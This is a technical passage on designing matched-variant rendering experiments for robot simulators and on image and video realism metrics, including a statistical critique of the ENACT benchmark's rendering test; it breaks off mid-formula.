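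If every frame uses the same random seed, a path tracer's grain stays still on the screen while objects move behind it. The seed should change from frame to frame, in the same sequence for every version. The grain will still differ between versions, because switching off an effect changes how the renderer uses its random numbers. If the experiment also randomises textures or lamps, the experimenter should draw those values once and reuse them in every version.

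Grain takes up a large share of a compressed video's data, so at a fixed bit rate, a grainy version of an episode loses more real detail than a clean one. Lossless images, such as the PNG files that NVIDIA's example program writes, avoid this problem. Every version should also be resized with the same method.

The model under test may be random as well. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, dealt with this when they re-rendered identical simulated states with different table and wall textures. They kept the robot, objects and cameras fixed and measured how much a policy's planned actions changed:

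$$D_{\text{bg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, d\big(a_\theta(O^u;\epsilon),\; a_\theta(O;\epsilon)\big)\big]$$

$O$ is the original image, $O^u$ shows the same state with new textures, $a_\theta$ is the short run of actions the policy produces, and $d$ is a normalised root-mean-square difference. The policy generates its actions from random noise $\epsilon$, and Ding and colleagues used the same noise for both images. With different noise, $D_{\text{bg}}$ would be above zero even for two identical images. The same measure would work for matched variants that differ in renderer settings instead of textures.

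### Brightness

Suppose 60 per cent of the light on a countertop comes directly from lamps and 40 per cent arrives indirectly. Switching off indirect light leaves the counter 60 per cent as bright as before, and the inside of a cupboard that no lamp reaches directly goes black. If a model then scores worse, the cause could be the missing indirect light or the darker picture.

An exposure-matched control separates the two by brightening the reduced version with a single factor:

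$$g = \frac{\overline{Y}_{\text{full}}}{\overline{Y}_{\text{reduced}}}, \qquad Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B$$

$\overline{Y}$ is the average luminance over the episode. If the counter is typical of the scene, $g$ is $1/0.6$, or about 1.67. This gain restores the counter's old brightness but leaves the cupboard black, so any remaining drop in score has more to do with where the light falls than with how much there is.

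The values of $R$, $G$ and $B$ must be proportional to the amount of light, unlike the values in an ordinary image file. In such a file, halving the light from 50 to 25 per cent of the maximum lowers the stored value from 188 to 137, a factor of 1.37 instead of 2. The experimenter should therefore calculate and apply $g$ before the renderer converts the image for display. The renderer's automatic exposure should be off, and one value of $g$ should cover the whole episode, because a separate value for each frame would make the picture's brightness pulse whenever a white fridge door swings into view.

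Brightening also amplifies grain and can turn highlights plain white. Dimming the full version by the same factor is a useful second control. If the dimmed full version scores as badly as the reduced one, darkness alone can explain the drop.

### Noise, sharpness and earlier frames

A simplified version often has more grain than the path-traced one. A noise-only control keeps all the path tracer's lighting effects and adds only the grain, by using fewer samples and no denoiser. To choose the sample count, the experimenter can render one state twice with different seeds, subtract the images, measure the standard deviation over a plain wall and divide by $\sqrt{2}$. If this gives 0.05 for the simplified renderer and 0.02 for the path tracer at 64 samples per pixel, the square-root rule gives the count that matches them:

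$$N = 64 \times \left(\frac{0.02}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 10$$

Every version should use the same mode of DLSS, NVIDIA's upscaler, because upscaling affects sharpness. Turning DLSS off in only one version also changes noise and the use of earlier frames. Isaac Lab uses DLSS for denoising by default, so a frame may still be filtered after the user disables the separate deep-learning denoiser. NVIDIA's example replay program sets DLSS to Quality mode, which can override an earlier choice.

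Filters that reuse earlier frames need time to settle. With a running average in which each new frame counts for a tenth, the old image's share takes 44 frames to fall below 1 per cent. One can either render every state in order, as a real-time system would, which may leave trails behind moving objects, or hold each state still for about 50 renders and save only the last. Either method works if all versions use it. Jumping directly between key moments can leave traces of one moment in the next. NVIDIA's example captures only ten moments of an episode by default, but still steps through every frame in between.

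### Missing evidence

Some render settings remove the information needed to answer a question about the video. With translucency off, a glass may look solid and hide the water in it, and with reflections off, the bright line on the water's surface may vanish too. Any model would then have to guess, even if the image were brightened.

Even a few such questions can distort a result. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and 20 are about whether a glass is full. A model that gets all 20 right with translucency on, but only half right by guessing with it off, loses five percentage points even if its answers to the other 180 don't change. Before the experimenter runs the model, people should mark which questions they can answer from each version, so that the experimenter can score the unanswerable ones separately.

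### Choosing which versions to render

The simplest design uses a series of presets, such as low, medium and high, and tests each one only as a whole. Between Jin and colleagues' medium and high presets, for example, the sample count, path depth and denoiser all change, so a single measured difference combines seven unknowns: three separate effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction.

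A single-switch design changes one setting at a time from a common baseline. In Isaac Lab, a user can do this by loading a preset and overriding part of it, for example with `RenderCfg(rendering_mode="quality", enable_reflections=False)`. A preset chosen on the command line takes precedence over the one in the script, so a leftover command-line option can change the baseline.

A factorial design renders every combination. With three effects that are each on or off, there are eight versions. Here are invented scores for a model that answers the same questions about each one:

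| Reflections | Ambient occlusion | Denoising | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 60 |
| On | Off | Off | 64 |
| Off | On | Off | 60 |
| Off | Off | On | 62 |
| On | On | Off | 64 |
| On | Off | On | 66 |
| Off | On | On | 70 |
| On | On | On | 74 |

The main effect of a setting is the average score with it on minus the average with it off. For reflections this is $67 - 63 = 4$ points, and the gain is the same whatever the other settings are.

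Ambient occlusion also has a main effect of four points, but that average is misleading. With denoising on, ambient occlusion raises the score from 64 to 72, averaged over the two reflection settings. With denoising off, the average is 62 either way. The interaction is the difference between these two gains:

$$(72 - 64) - (62 - 62) = 8$$

This could happen if grain hides the dark line where a pan meets a burner. Rendering the line would then help only when a denoiser makes it visible.

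A ladder of presets would miss this. Suppose denoising adds only two points without ambient occlusion, but a laboratory tests only three presets: low has everything off, medium adds reflections and ambient occlusion, and high also adds denoising. If the scores are 60, 64 and 74, denoising appears to be worth ten points, and the laboratory might buy a better denoiser and leave ambient occlusion off.

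The single-switch design gives different results depending on the baseline. With everything off, turning on each of the three switches alone raises the score by 4, 0 and 2 points, a total of 6. With everything on, turning off each switch alone lowers it by 4, 8 and 10 points, a total of 22. The actual difference between all off and all on is 14 points. An experimenter who uses only one baseline can't detect this mismatch without also testing the opposite extreme.

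Interactions of this size occur in practice. Jin and colleagues used different kinds of domain randomisation to train a policy to stack two bowls, then tested it on a real robot. The success rate was 26.2 per cent without randomisation, 49.6 with varied table heights, 42.3 with varied camera positions and 40.4 with varied backgrounds. If these gains were additive, training with all three variations would give 79.9 per cent, but it gave 60.0. They did not test the factors in pairs, so their results cannot show which gains overlap.

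Rendering only half the combinations saves time but can mix up the effects. Suppose the experimenter keeps the three versions with exactly one effect on and the version with all three on. The apparent effect of reflections is then

$$\frac{64 + 74}{2} - \frac{60 + 62}{2} = 8$$

which is twice the true value, because the interaction between ambient occlusion and denoising has leaked into it. The full set is often affordable anyway. At the 58 frames per second that robosuite gives for ray tracing, eight versions of 100 one-minute clips take about seven hours.

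Isaac Sim's path-tracing modes lack separate switches for reflections and ambient occlusion, but an experimenter can build the same kind of design by varying sample count, bounce limits and denoising. Exposure matching can be another factor, with each version rendered both without brightness adjustment and at matched brightness. The example already includes one noise-only comparison, between the two versions that have reflections and ambient occlusion on and differ only in denoising.

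Since every version uses the same questions, the analysis should compare answers question by question. Suppose a model answers about 65 per cent of 400 questions correctly. Between two versions, 30 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, for a net loss of five percentage points. The standard error is about 1.6 points if the analysis pairs the questions, and 3.4 if it treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Only the paired analysis clearly distinguishes the loss from chance. Wang and colleagues used an unpaired test, which made small effects harder to detect.

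### Checking that only appearance changed

Most simulators can output a segmentation mask, which labels the object at each pixel, and a depth map, which gives each pixel's distance from the camera. Neither depends on lighting, so both should match across versions. The tolerances below are suggested starting points, not an established standard.

| Check | Suggested tolerance |
|---|---|
| Renderer settings in effect | Only the intended entries differ |
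| Object and robot poses after replay | Within 0.01 mm and 0.01 degrees of the recording |
| Segmentation masks | Identical, or under 0.5% of pixels differ, all within one pixel of an outline |
| Depth maps | Within 1 mm for 99.5% of pixels, with exceptions only at outlines |
| Average luminance after exposure matching | Within 2% over the episode |
| Same settings rendered twice with different seeds | Score difference well below the effect under study |

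The small allowance at outlines is needed because some anti-aliasing methods shift the camera by a fraction of a pixel in each frame. The allowance is still small enough to reveal a timing error. At 30 frames per second, a gripper moving at 30 cm per second travels 1 cm between frames. That is about four pixels in a 512-pixel-wide image from a camera one metre away with a 60-degree view.

A looser overlap score can hide such errors. When Wang and colleagues prompted an image generator to make simulator frames look real, they asked for an overlap of at least 0.98 between old and new masks. A square robot body 300 pixels wide could move three pixels sideways and still meet that limit, though they set tighter limits on some outlines, such as the knife's. Some tolerance makes sense for an image generator, which has to redraw the whole picture, but a renderer working from identical states should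 not move anything.

Masks and depth maps do not show a missing texture or a lamp that failed to load. The image of plain surface colours that some denoisers use as a guide will show a missing texture, because it contains no lighting, and comparing the lists of lights and their brightness will show a missing lamp. Neither check shows whether the evidence for an answer is still visible, since a full glass and an empty one may have the same outline, depth and surface colour.

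People therefore need to look at the frames, especially those around contact. The contact times must come from the original run, because state replay does not calculate contacts. A reasonable test uses 100 frames from each version, taken just before and just after the gripper touches something. Reviewers see the frames in random order and say whether the gripper is touching the object. If they are right 97 times with the full version and 80 times with the reduced one, the reduced version has lost evidence about contact. The standard error of that difference is about four points, so a drop of ten or more is a sensible warning level. Each reviewer should see a given moment in only one version, because someone who has seen the contact clearly may remember it when judging the darker frame.

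## Measuring how far rendered footage is from real footage

Matched variants show how much a renderer setting changes a frame. To tell whether the change brings the frame closer to reality, we need real footage and a measure of distance. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare a rendered frame with a real photograph of the same moment from the same viewpoint. FID, KID and FVD compare a collection of rendered images or clips with a real collection, so the two collections do not have to show the same events.

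### Comparing aligned frames

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. *RoboSnap* (2026), a method for rebuilding real robot scenes in simulation, uses the standard calculation, with colour values from 0 to 1:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{3|\Omega|}\sum_{u\in\Omega}\sum_{c}\big(I_c(u)-\hat I_c(u)\big)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

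Here $I$ is the real frame, $\hat I$ the rendered one, $\Omega$ the set of pixels and $c$ the colour channel. A typical error of 0.1 gives 20 decibels (dB), and halving the error adds 6 dB.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows $x$ and $y$ of the two frames and averages the results. A score of 1 means the frames are identical:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

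The left-hand factor compares average brightness, and the right-hand factor compares the pattern of light and dark. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. If a smooth wall has brightness 0.5 in the photograph and 0.4 in the rendering, PSNR is a poor 20 dB, but SSIM is 0.98. If the brightness is right but the rendered wall has grain with a standard deviation of 0.05, PSNR rises to 26 dB, while SSIM drops to about 0.26 because the photograph has no pattern there for the grain to match.

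LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained neural network, such as the image classifier AlexNet, and adds up the weighted differences between the network's internal features for each image. The weights were fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. A lower score means the images are more similar. Blur that removes the grain of a wooden table may lower PSNR only slightly but raise LPIPS noticeably.

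All three need accurate alignment. *PhyVisGen* used printed markers to give the simulator and the real robot a shared coordinate system, then ran the same motion in both. It reports these averages for scenes with a beaker, a flask and a dish:

| Renderer | PSNR (higher is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | 16.40 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| PhyVisGen's path tracer, uncorrected | 17.31 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
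| SAPIEN | 18.45 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| PhyVisGen's path tracer, with colour correction | 23.87 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

SAPIEN, another robot simulator, scores better than the uncorrected path tracer on PSNR but worse on SSIM and LPIPS. The comparison also includes differences other than rendering. In the same recordings, Isaac Sim's rigid gripper overlapped the outline of the real, soft one by only 39 to 56 per cent, so the gripper's shape may account for part of Isaac Sim's low score.

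Aligned real frames are often unavailable. In *RoboRender*, Huang, Ai and colleagues (2026) had no real counterparts for the videos they generated from simulated scenes, so they asked 50 people to choose between videos shown side by side.

### Comparing collections

FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), a paper on image generators. An image classifier called Inception converts each frame into 2,048 numbers, its features. FID then treats each collection as a multidimensional normal distribution and measures the distance between the two:

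$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

$\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real frames' features, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those of the rendered frames. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real frames have mean 5 and variance 4, and the rendered frames have mean 4 and variance 1, then

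$$\text{FID} = (5-4)^2 + (2-1)^2 = 2$$

Half of this distance comes from a shifted average and half from too little variety among the rendered frames, so a renderer change that corrected only the average would halve the distance.

Much of FID can depend on a scene's contents. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the score among directions in feature space. When they compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary photographs, one direction accounted for 24 per cent of the distance, and it mainly tracked how cluttered or simple a scene was. A simulated kitchen with three objects on the counter may therefore score badly against real, cluttered kitchens however well the renderer handles light.

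FVD, the Fréchet video distance, applies the same formula to features of short clips. The features usually come from I3D, a network that its developers trained to recognise human actions. KID, the kernel Inception distance, uses Inception features but does not assume a normal distribution:

$$\text{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(a,b)=\Big(\frac{a^\top b}{d}+1\Big)^3$$

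Here $x$ and $x'$ are the feature vectors of two different real frames, $y$ and $y'$ are the feature vectors of two different rendered frames, and $d$ is the number of features in each vector. KID is zero on average when both collections come from the same source.

### Small samples

FID, by contrast, is too high on average when the sample is small. In the example above, suppose the feature is normally distributed and the experimenter has ten independent frames of each kind. The squared difference between the two sample means averages $1 + 4/10 + 1/10 = 1.5$ instead of 1, because squaring turns chance errors in either direction into extra distance. The squared difference in standard deviations averages about 1.2. The estimated FID therefore averages 2.7 instead of the true 2. With 20 frames of each kind it averages 2.35, and with 1,000 it averages 2.007. Comparing ten real frames with ten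 others from the same footage would give an average FID of 1.2, although the true distance is zero.

The problem is much worse with 2,048 features. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for normally distributed features and a known reference collection, the worst-case bias grows in proportion to $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of samples. The paper also cites an artificial example with 2,048 features in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

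*Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) found a milder effect on its image benchmark. FID averaged 0.66 higher with 25,000 images than with 50,000, and the ranking did not change. But *HistoFID* (2026) points out that the bias also depends on the model under evaluation, so equal sample sizes do not guarantee a correct ranking. A grainy rendering and a clean one could have different biases at the same sample size.

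One correction relies on the bias shrinking predictably as the sample grows. The experimenter divides $N$ samples into groups of $N/3$ and $2N/3$, calculates FID for each, and subtracts the smaller group's score from twice the larger group's. In the one-feature example with 30 frames, this gives $2\times2.35-2.7=2.0$ on average. KID is another option. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), shrinking the sample to 50 images inflated FID by a median of 29 per cent but did not inflate KID. A single KID estimate from a small sample is still noisy.

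Robot video contains less independent data than its frame count suggests, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ten thousand frames at 30 frames per second cover less than six minutes. An experimenter should count episodes and scenes as well as frames, and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole episodes.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. The video generator Cosmos-Transfer2.5 has an FID of 43 in Huang and colleagues' test and 230 in *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The two tests used different footage and control inputs.

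### How each rendering setting should move the scores

The table gives predictions based on how the measures work.

| Change in the rendered footage | PSNR | SSIM and LPIPS | FID and KID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain from too few samples | Worse | Much worse on plain surfaces | Worse | Worse |
| Fine texture lost to a denoiser | Little change, sometimes better | Worse | Somewhat worse | Somewhat worse |
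| Missing contact shadows | Almost no change | Slightly worse | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Missing reflections | Depends on the area of shiny surfaces | Worse on those surfaces | Worse if they fill much of the frame | Same as FID |
| Too few bounces | Worse, because the frame is darker | Slightly worse, except in black corners | Somewhat worse | Somewhat worse |
| Flicker between otherwise good frames | Almost no change | Almost no change | Almost no change | Worse, sometimes only slightly |

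For the simplified frames in *ENACT*, Wang and colleagues switched off reflections, ambient occlusion, DLSS, sampled lighting, ambient light and Flow, NVIDIA's simulation of smoke and fire. Flow should make no difference in a kitchen without smoke or fire. Ambient light could have the largest effect on PSNR because it changes the brightness of almost every surface.

How much an effect changes a score can be a poor guide to its importance. Isaac Sim's PSNR of 16.40 dB in the PhyVisGen comparison corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.0229. Grain with a standard deviation of 0.05 would add 0.0025 to that error and lower PSNR by about 0.45 dB. If a 640 by 360 frame lacked a contact shadow 60 pixels long and 10 pixels high, leaving that strip 0.3 too bright, the error would rise by only 0.00023 and PSNR would fall by 0.04 dB. Moving a gripper 100 pixels square sideways by three pixels, against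 a table that differs from it by 0.4 in brightness, would add nearly twice as much error as the missing shadow.

Yet a robot policy may depend on that shadow. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that puts a spoon on a towel. The policy succeeded in 42 per cent of real-world trials, 49 per cent of simulated trials with soft shadows, and 12 per cent of simulated trials without shadows. The version without shadows pasted simulated objects onto a photograph, so shadows may not account for the whole difference, but the 37-point drop is far larger than you would expect from any of these scores.

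Flicker shows up only in measures that use several frames, and the usual FVD is only weakly sensitive to it. Lee and Kim repeated an earlier test that blurs real clips either with the same blur throughout or with a new random blur of equal severity in every frame, which produces flicker. FVD was 1.41 times as high for the flickering clips as for the steadily blurred ones at the mildest severity, but only 1.07 times as high at the harshest. Features from VideoMAE-v2, a video network trained without labels, were much more sensitive to flicker. With a fixed camera, the experimenter can also check for flicker directly by measuring how much each pixel varies over time in the real and rendered footage while the robot is still.

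### Classifiers and the features of the model under test

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell real frames from rendered ones and test it on frames it has not seen. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\text{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of images is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An accuracy of 50 per cent may also mean that the classifier was too weak to find the difference.

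High accuracy is even harder to interpret. A speck of dust on the real camera's lens could be enough for the classifier to score perfectly on every rendered version. To make the test more informative, an experimenter can use the same resolution and compression for all the footage, hold out whole scenes for testing, and give the classifier only small patches so it cannot recognise the room.

Even a successful robot policy may represent real and simulated images differently. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) trained a small classifier to tell real from simulated data using the features inside policies that had learned from both. The classifier was about 100 per cent accurate, even where the two sets of features seemed to overlap in a low-dimensional view. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar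 Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained on both kinds of data performed worse when the visual gap was removed completely. The physics still differed, and the policies could no longer tell from the images which physics applied. The smallest visual gap is therefore not always the best when training mixes real and simulated data.

To predict how one particular model will behave, the most relevant distance is usually the one between that model's own features. Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns an image into features and $h$ the part that turns features into an answer or an action. If $L$ is the most that $h$ can amplify a difference, then

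$$\|h(f(I))-h(f(\hat I))\| \le L\,\|f(I)-f(\hat I)\|$$

A rendering change that leaves the model's features the same cannot change its output, however much it lowers PSNR. Unchanged Inception features do not guarantee that the model's output stays the same. A missing shadow might hardly affect Inception's features but greatly affect those of a policy that uses shadows to judge height. A new floor pattern might greatly affect Inception's features and hardly affect the policy's.

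The feature distance is hard to interpret on its own, because $L$ may be large and some differences in the features have no effect on the output. It helps to compare it with the distance between two frames from the same renderer, one with the pan on the burner and one with the pan 1 cm above it. If switching off reflections moves the features by a tenth of that distance, the model can probably still tell the two pan positions apart. If it moves them by twice that distance, errors are more likely. This test works on matched variants without any real footage. When the model is available to run, it is better to compare its outputs directly, as Ding and colleagues did with planned actions.

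Yardi, Biruduganti and Ankile (2025), in *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap*, measured feature distances for 23 image encoders, using more than 50,000 real and simulated frames of a robot assembling a small table. They averaged the normalised features of each collection and scored each encoder by

$$\text{DIS} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\|\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{sim}}\|}{\sqrt{d^*}}\right)$$

where $d^*$ is the number of dimensions after compression. An encoder that gave every image the same features would have no gap at all and would be useless, so they also tested how well a simple linear model could recover the robot's actions from the features. The formula makes a higher score mean a smaller gap, but the paper sometimes treats a lower score as better, so its ranking of encoders is unreliable. They did not test the scores' predictions on a physical robot.

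There is therefore little evidence that feature distance predicts success, and the main argument for it is the inequality above. There is also some weak evidence against relying on general-purpose scores. *An Real-Sim-Real (RSR) Loop Framework for Generalizable Robotic Policy Transfer* (2025) added an SSIM-based comparison with real images to its method for tuning a simulator, and the robot performed no better.

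### The renderer's share of the gap

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis*, trace the difference in appearance to three causes: the imperfections of physical cameras, inaccurate materials and shapes, and the approximations in rendering algorithms. An experimenter can estimate the renderer's share by path tracing the same scene with so many samples and bounces that adding more makes no visible difference. With that image as a reference, the error splits into two parts:

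$$I_{\text{real}}-I_{\text{render}} = (I_{\text{real}}-I_{\text{ref}}) + (I_{\text{ref}}-I_{\text{render}})$$

Better ray tracing can remove only the error that comes from simplified rendering. Suppose the simplified frames have a squared error of 0.030 against real photographs, and the reference frames have 0.022, which falls to 0.008 after adding the real camera's measured lens distortion, exposure and colour response. Rendering then accounts for 0.008 of the error, the camera for 0.014, and the modelled geometry, textures, materials and lamps for the remaining 0.008. These shares depend somewhat on the order of the corrections, because errors can cancel. For example, if the modelled lamps are too bright and a short path depth makes the frame too dark, adding bounces will increase the error.

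Rendering with more samples does not correct the error from a wrong material. For example, a board that reflects half the light reaching it is recorded as 0.3 in a photograph taken under a lamp of brightness 0.6. If a modeller uses 0.3 as the board's reflectance, a renderer with the same lamp gives $0.3\times0.6=0.18$. More samples bring the result closer to 0.18 instead of the correct 0.3.

*PhyVisGen* avoids this double lighting by keeping the photographed colour of background surfaces and darkening them only where a simulated object blocks the light. A separate colour correction adjusts the red, green and blue values to match the real camera's frames. This correction raised PSNR by 6.56 dB, which means it removed 78 per cent of the squared error. The camera does not account for all of that error, because a correction fitted to real frames can also compensate for lamps of the wrong colour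 or brightness.

Missing scenery can matter even more. The raw simulator videos in *DemoFoundry* contain reconstructions of only the parts of the scene that the task needs. Compared with the real videos, they scored 8.5 dB in PSNR, 0.50 in SSIM, 0.63 in LPIPS, 237 in FID and 1,619 in FVD. That PSNR means a typical pixel error of 0.38, far more than ordinary grain or a few missing shadows could produce.

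No published study appears to use these six measures to compare several quality settings of one renderer with real robot footage. The closest is an experiment by Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*. They simulated a laboratory floor with traffic cones and changed one aspect of the images at a time. They compared the results using a method from their earlier *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022), which measures how differently a perception program performs on real and simulated images of similar content.

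For a cone detector trained on real photographs, leaving out lens distortion had the largest effect, making the simulation much less realistic. Using one ray per pixel instead of four, or removing reflections from the floor, made little difference. When detectors were trained on simulated images, the version with correct white balance was the worst predictor of real performance, because the real camera's colours were off. A neural network that restyled the whole image brought the simulation closer to reality than any of these changes did.

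These results suggest that the camera and the assets contributed more to the gap between rendered and real footage than the renderer did, at least for finding cones. They provide little evidence about path tracing, because the extra rays only smoothed the edges of objects, and no version added or removed indirect light. They also may not apply to tasks such as setting down a pan, which takes more precision than finding a cone.

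## Testing a trained model on re-rendered footage

To find out whether a finished model answers differently when the renderer changes, an experimenter has to give it matched variants and compare its answers, because image distances cannot show this. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison in November 2025 as part of ENACT, their ordering test. They found no significant effect of rendering, but their experiment was too small, and their statistical test too weak, to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

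### The two ordering tasks

ENACT's images come from one recorded episode of each of 29 household activities in BEHAVIOR. The simulator records facts about the scene, such as whether the fridge is open, which gripper holds the knife and whether the pan is touching the burner. A frame becomes a candidate key frame when one of 11 kinds of fact changes, unless the change nearly repeats the last one. Each question uses 3 to 10 of these key frames, in order but not necessarily consecutive. An "action" is a written description of what changed between two frames, not a motor command.

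In the forward task, the model receives the first image, the actions in their correct order and the remaining images shuffled, and must put those images in order. In one three-frame question, the robot first moves a cutting board from the countertop to the sink, then puts a carving knife down on the countertop. The model must identify which of the two shuffled images shows the board in the sink with the knife still in the gripper.

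The inverse task shuffles the actions instead. One question shows six images of the kitchen episode with the frying pan. The correct order is to open the fridge, pick up a cabbage, pick up the pan, set the pan with diced cabbage on the burner, and pick up the knife. Suppose a model swaps the last two actions. It gets three of the five steps right, so its pairwise accuracy is 60 per cent:

$$\text{PA} = \frac{\text{steps that pass the check}}{L-1} = \frac{3}{5}$$

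$L$ is the number of frames, so there are $L-1$ steps between them. (The paper's formula divides by $L$, but a fully correct answer can score 1 only if the divisor is $L-1$.) Task accuracy, a stricter measure, gives this answer zero. The checker accepts alternative orders if they fit the recorded changes.

Despite its name, pairwise accuracy depends on the position of each action, not on whether two actions are in the right relative order. If the knife belongs last but the model puts it first, every action is in the wrong position and the score is zero, even if the other four are in the correct order. One misread image can therefore remove most of the score for a question, which makes individual scores vary widely.

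The next table shows the average pairwise accuracy of the two models in the rendering test and of trained human annotators on the full benchmark of 8,972 questions. InternVL3.5-241B is an open-weight model from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

| | Forward, 3 frames | Forward, 6 | Forward, 9 | Inverse, 3 | Inverse, 6 | Inverse, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 63.4 | 46.7 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 55.0 |
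| InternVL3.5-241B | 75.8 | 45.9 | 27.9 | 82.3 | 53.4 | 34.1 |
| People | 93.6 | 93.9 | 94.8 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 96.3 |

On average, a random order puts one item in its correct place, however many items there are. Guessing therefore scores about 50 per cent with three frames, 20 per cent with six and 12.5 per cent with nine, or slightly more where the checker accepts alternatives. On nine-frame forward questions, InternVL3.5 scores only about 15 points above guessing, so even very poor images could not lower its score much.

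### The rendering test

For each task, Wang and colleagues chose 50 questions at each of three lengths (3, 6 and 9 frames), making 300 in total. They prepared four versions of the images and kept the wording and correct answers the same.

| Version | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Isaac Sim's ray tracing with its default effects |
| Path tracing | Isaac Sim's built-in path tracer |
| "Ray Tracing Only" | Ray tracing with reflections, DLSS, ambient occlusion, sampled lighting, ambient light and Flow off |
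| "Realistic" | Simulator frames restyled as photographs by OpenAI's image generator GPT-image-1 |

Both models answered the questions with every version, and Wang and colleagues compared the scores with the baseline. Every p-value was at least 0.2. They call the differences small, which they define as less than five percentage points. They conclude that the models struggle with multi-step reasoning rather than with image realism. On the project's website, they describe both models as "robust to image realism variations on our tasks".

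Some details of the experiment are unclear. The path-traced version is described without a sample count, path depth or denoiser, so those frames could be nearly noise-free or quite grainy. According to the main text, the "Ray Tracing Only" version also had "stage lights" disabled, but the appendix doesn't list them. Turning off the lamps in a kitchen could change the picture far more than turning off reflections. GPT-5 mini is the main model in the text, but the bar charts are labelled GPT-5.

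The paper also defines the difference $\Delta$ in two opposite ways. In the text, $\Delta$ is the baseline score minus the new version's score, so a positive number means the new version did worse. In the figure caption, a negative number means it did worse. The paper probably uses the caption's definition, because the text elsewhere reports a drop in accuracy as $\Delta = -0.13$.

That drop came from raising the camera. Wang and colleagues used the same 300 questions to test several camera changes, and some of those clearly hurt GPT-5 mini:

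| Camera change | Effect on GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|
| Aperture 30 instead of 40 | No significant change |
| Aperture 60 or 80, or a fisheye lens | Significantly worse, $p \le 0.01$ |
| Camera 0.5 m higher than the usual 1.75 m | 13 points worse on the forward task; 6 points worse on the inverse task, not significant |
| Camera 0.25 m lower | No significant change |

InternVL3.5 also lost more than five points with the unusual cameras, though fewer of its results were significant. "Aperture" here sets the width of the camera's view, so going from 40 to 80 halves the width and height of every object in the image, and a knife covers a quarter as many pixels. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' preference for human-like views, but the smaller objects could also explain much of the loss. Under either explanation, the test can detect a large change in the images. Changing the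 renderer had a smaller effect than changing the camera, or no effect.

### Pairing the questions

Wang and colleagues chose an unpaired test, Welch's t-test, because each question ran in a separate session. Separate sessions stop one answer from influencing another, but both sets of scores still come from the same questions. A nine-frame question about a crowded fridge is likely to be harder than a three-frame question about an open door in every rendering. An unpaired test counts this variation in difficulty as noise, while a paired test removes most of it by taking the difference between the two scores for each question.

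If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $n$ is the number of questions and $\rho$ is the correlation between a question's scores in the two versions, the standard errors of the difference are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

A standard deviation of 0.35 is a reasonable assumption because scores on three-frame questions are nearly all-or-nothing. At GPT-5 mini's forward score of 87.5 per cent, all-or-nothing scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.875 \times 0.125} \approx 0.33$. With 150 questions and a correlation of 0.8, the unpaired standard error is 0.040 and the paired one is 0.018.

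If simplified rendering lowered a model's score by 4.5 points on those 150 questions, the unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.27 and the paired test about 0.013. The published results would still show a "small" difference and a p-value above 0.2, even though the data contained fairly good evidence of a real effect. Wang and colleagues have released the code for these experiments, so other researchers can repeat them with a paired test.

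### How small an effect the test could detect

The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant difference when there really is one of a given size. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experiment needs

$$n_{\text{unpaired}} = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}, \qquad n_{\text{paired}} = (1-\rho)\,n_{\text{unpaired}}$$

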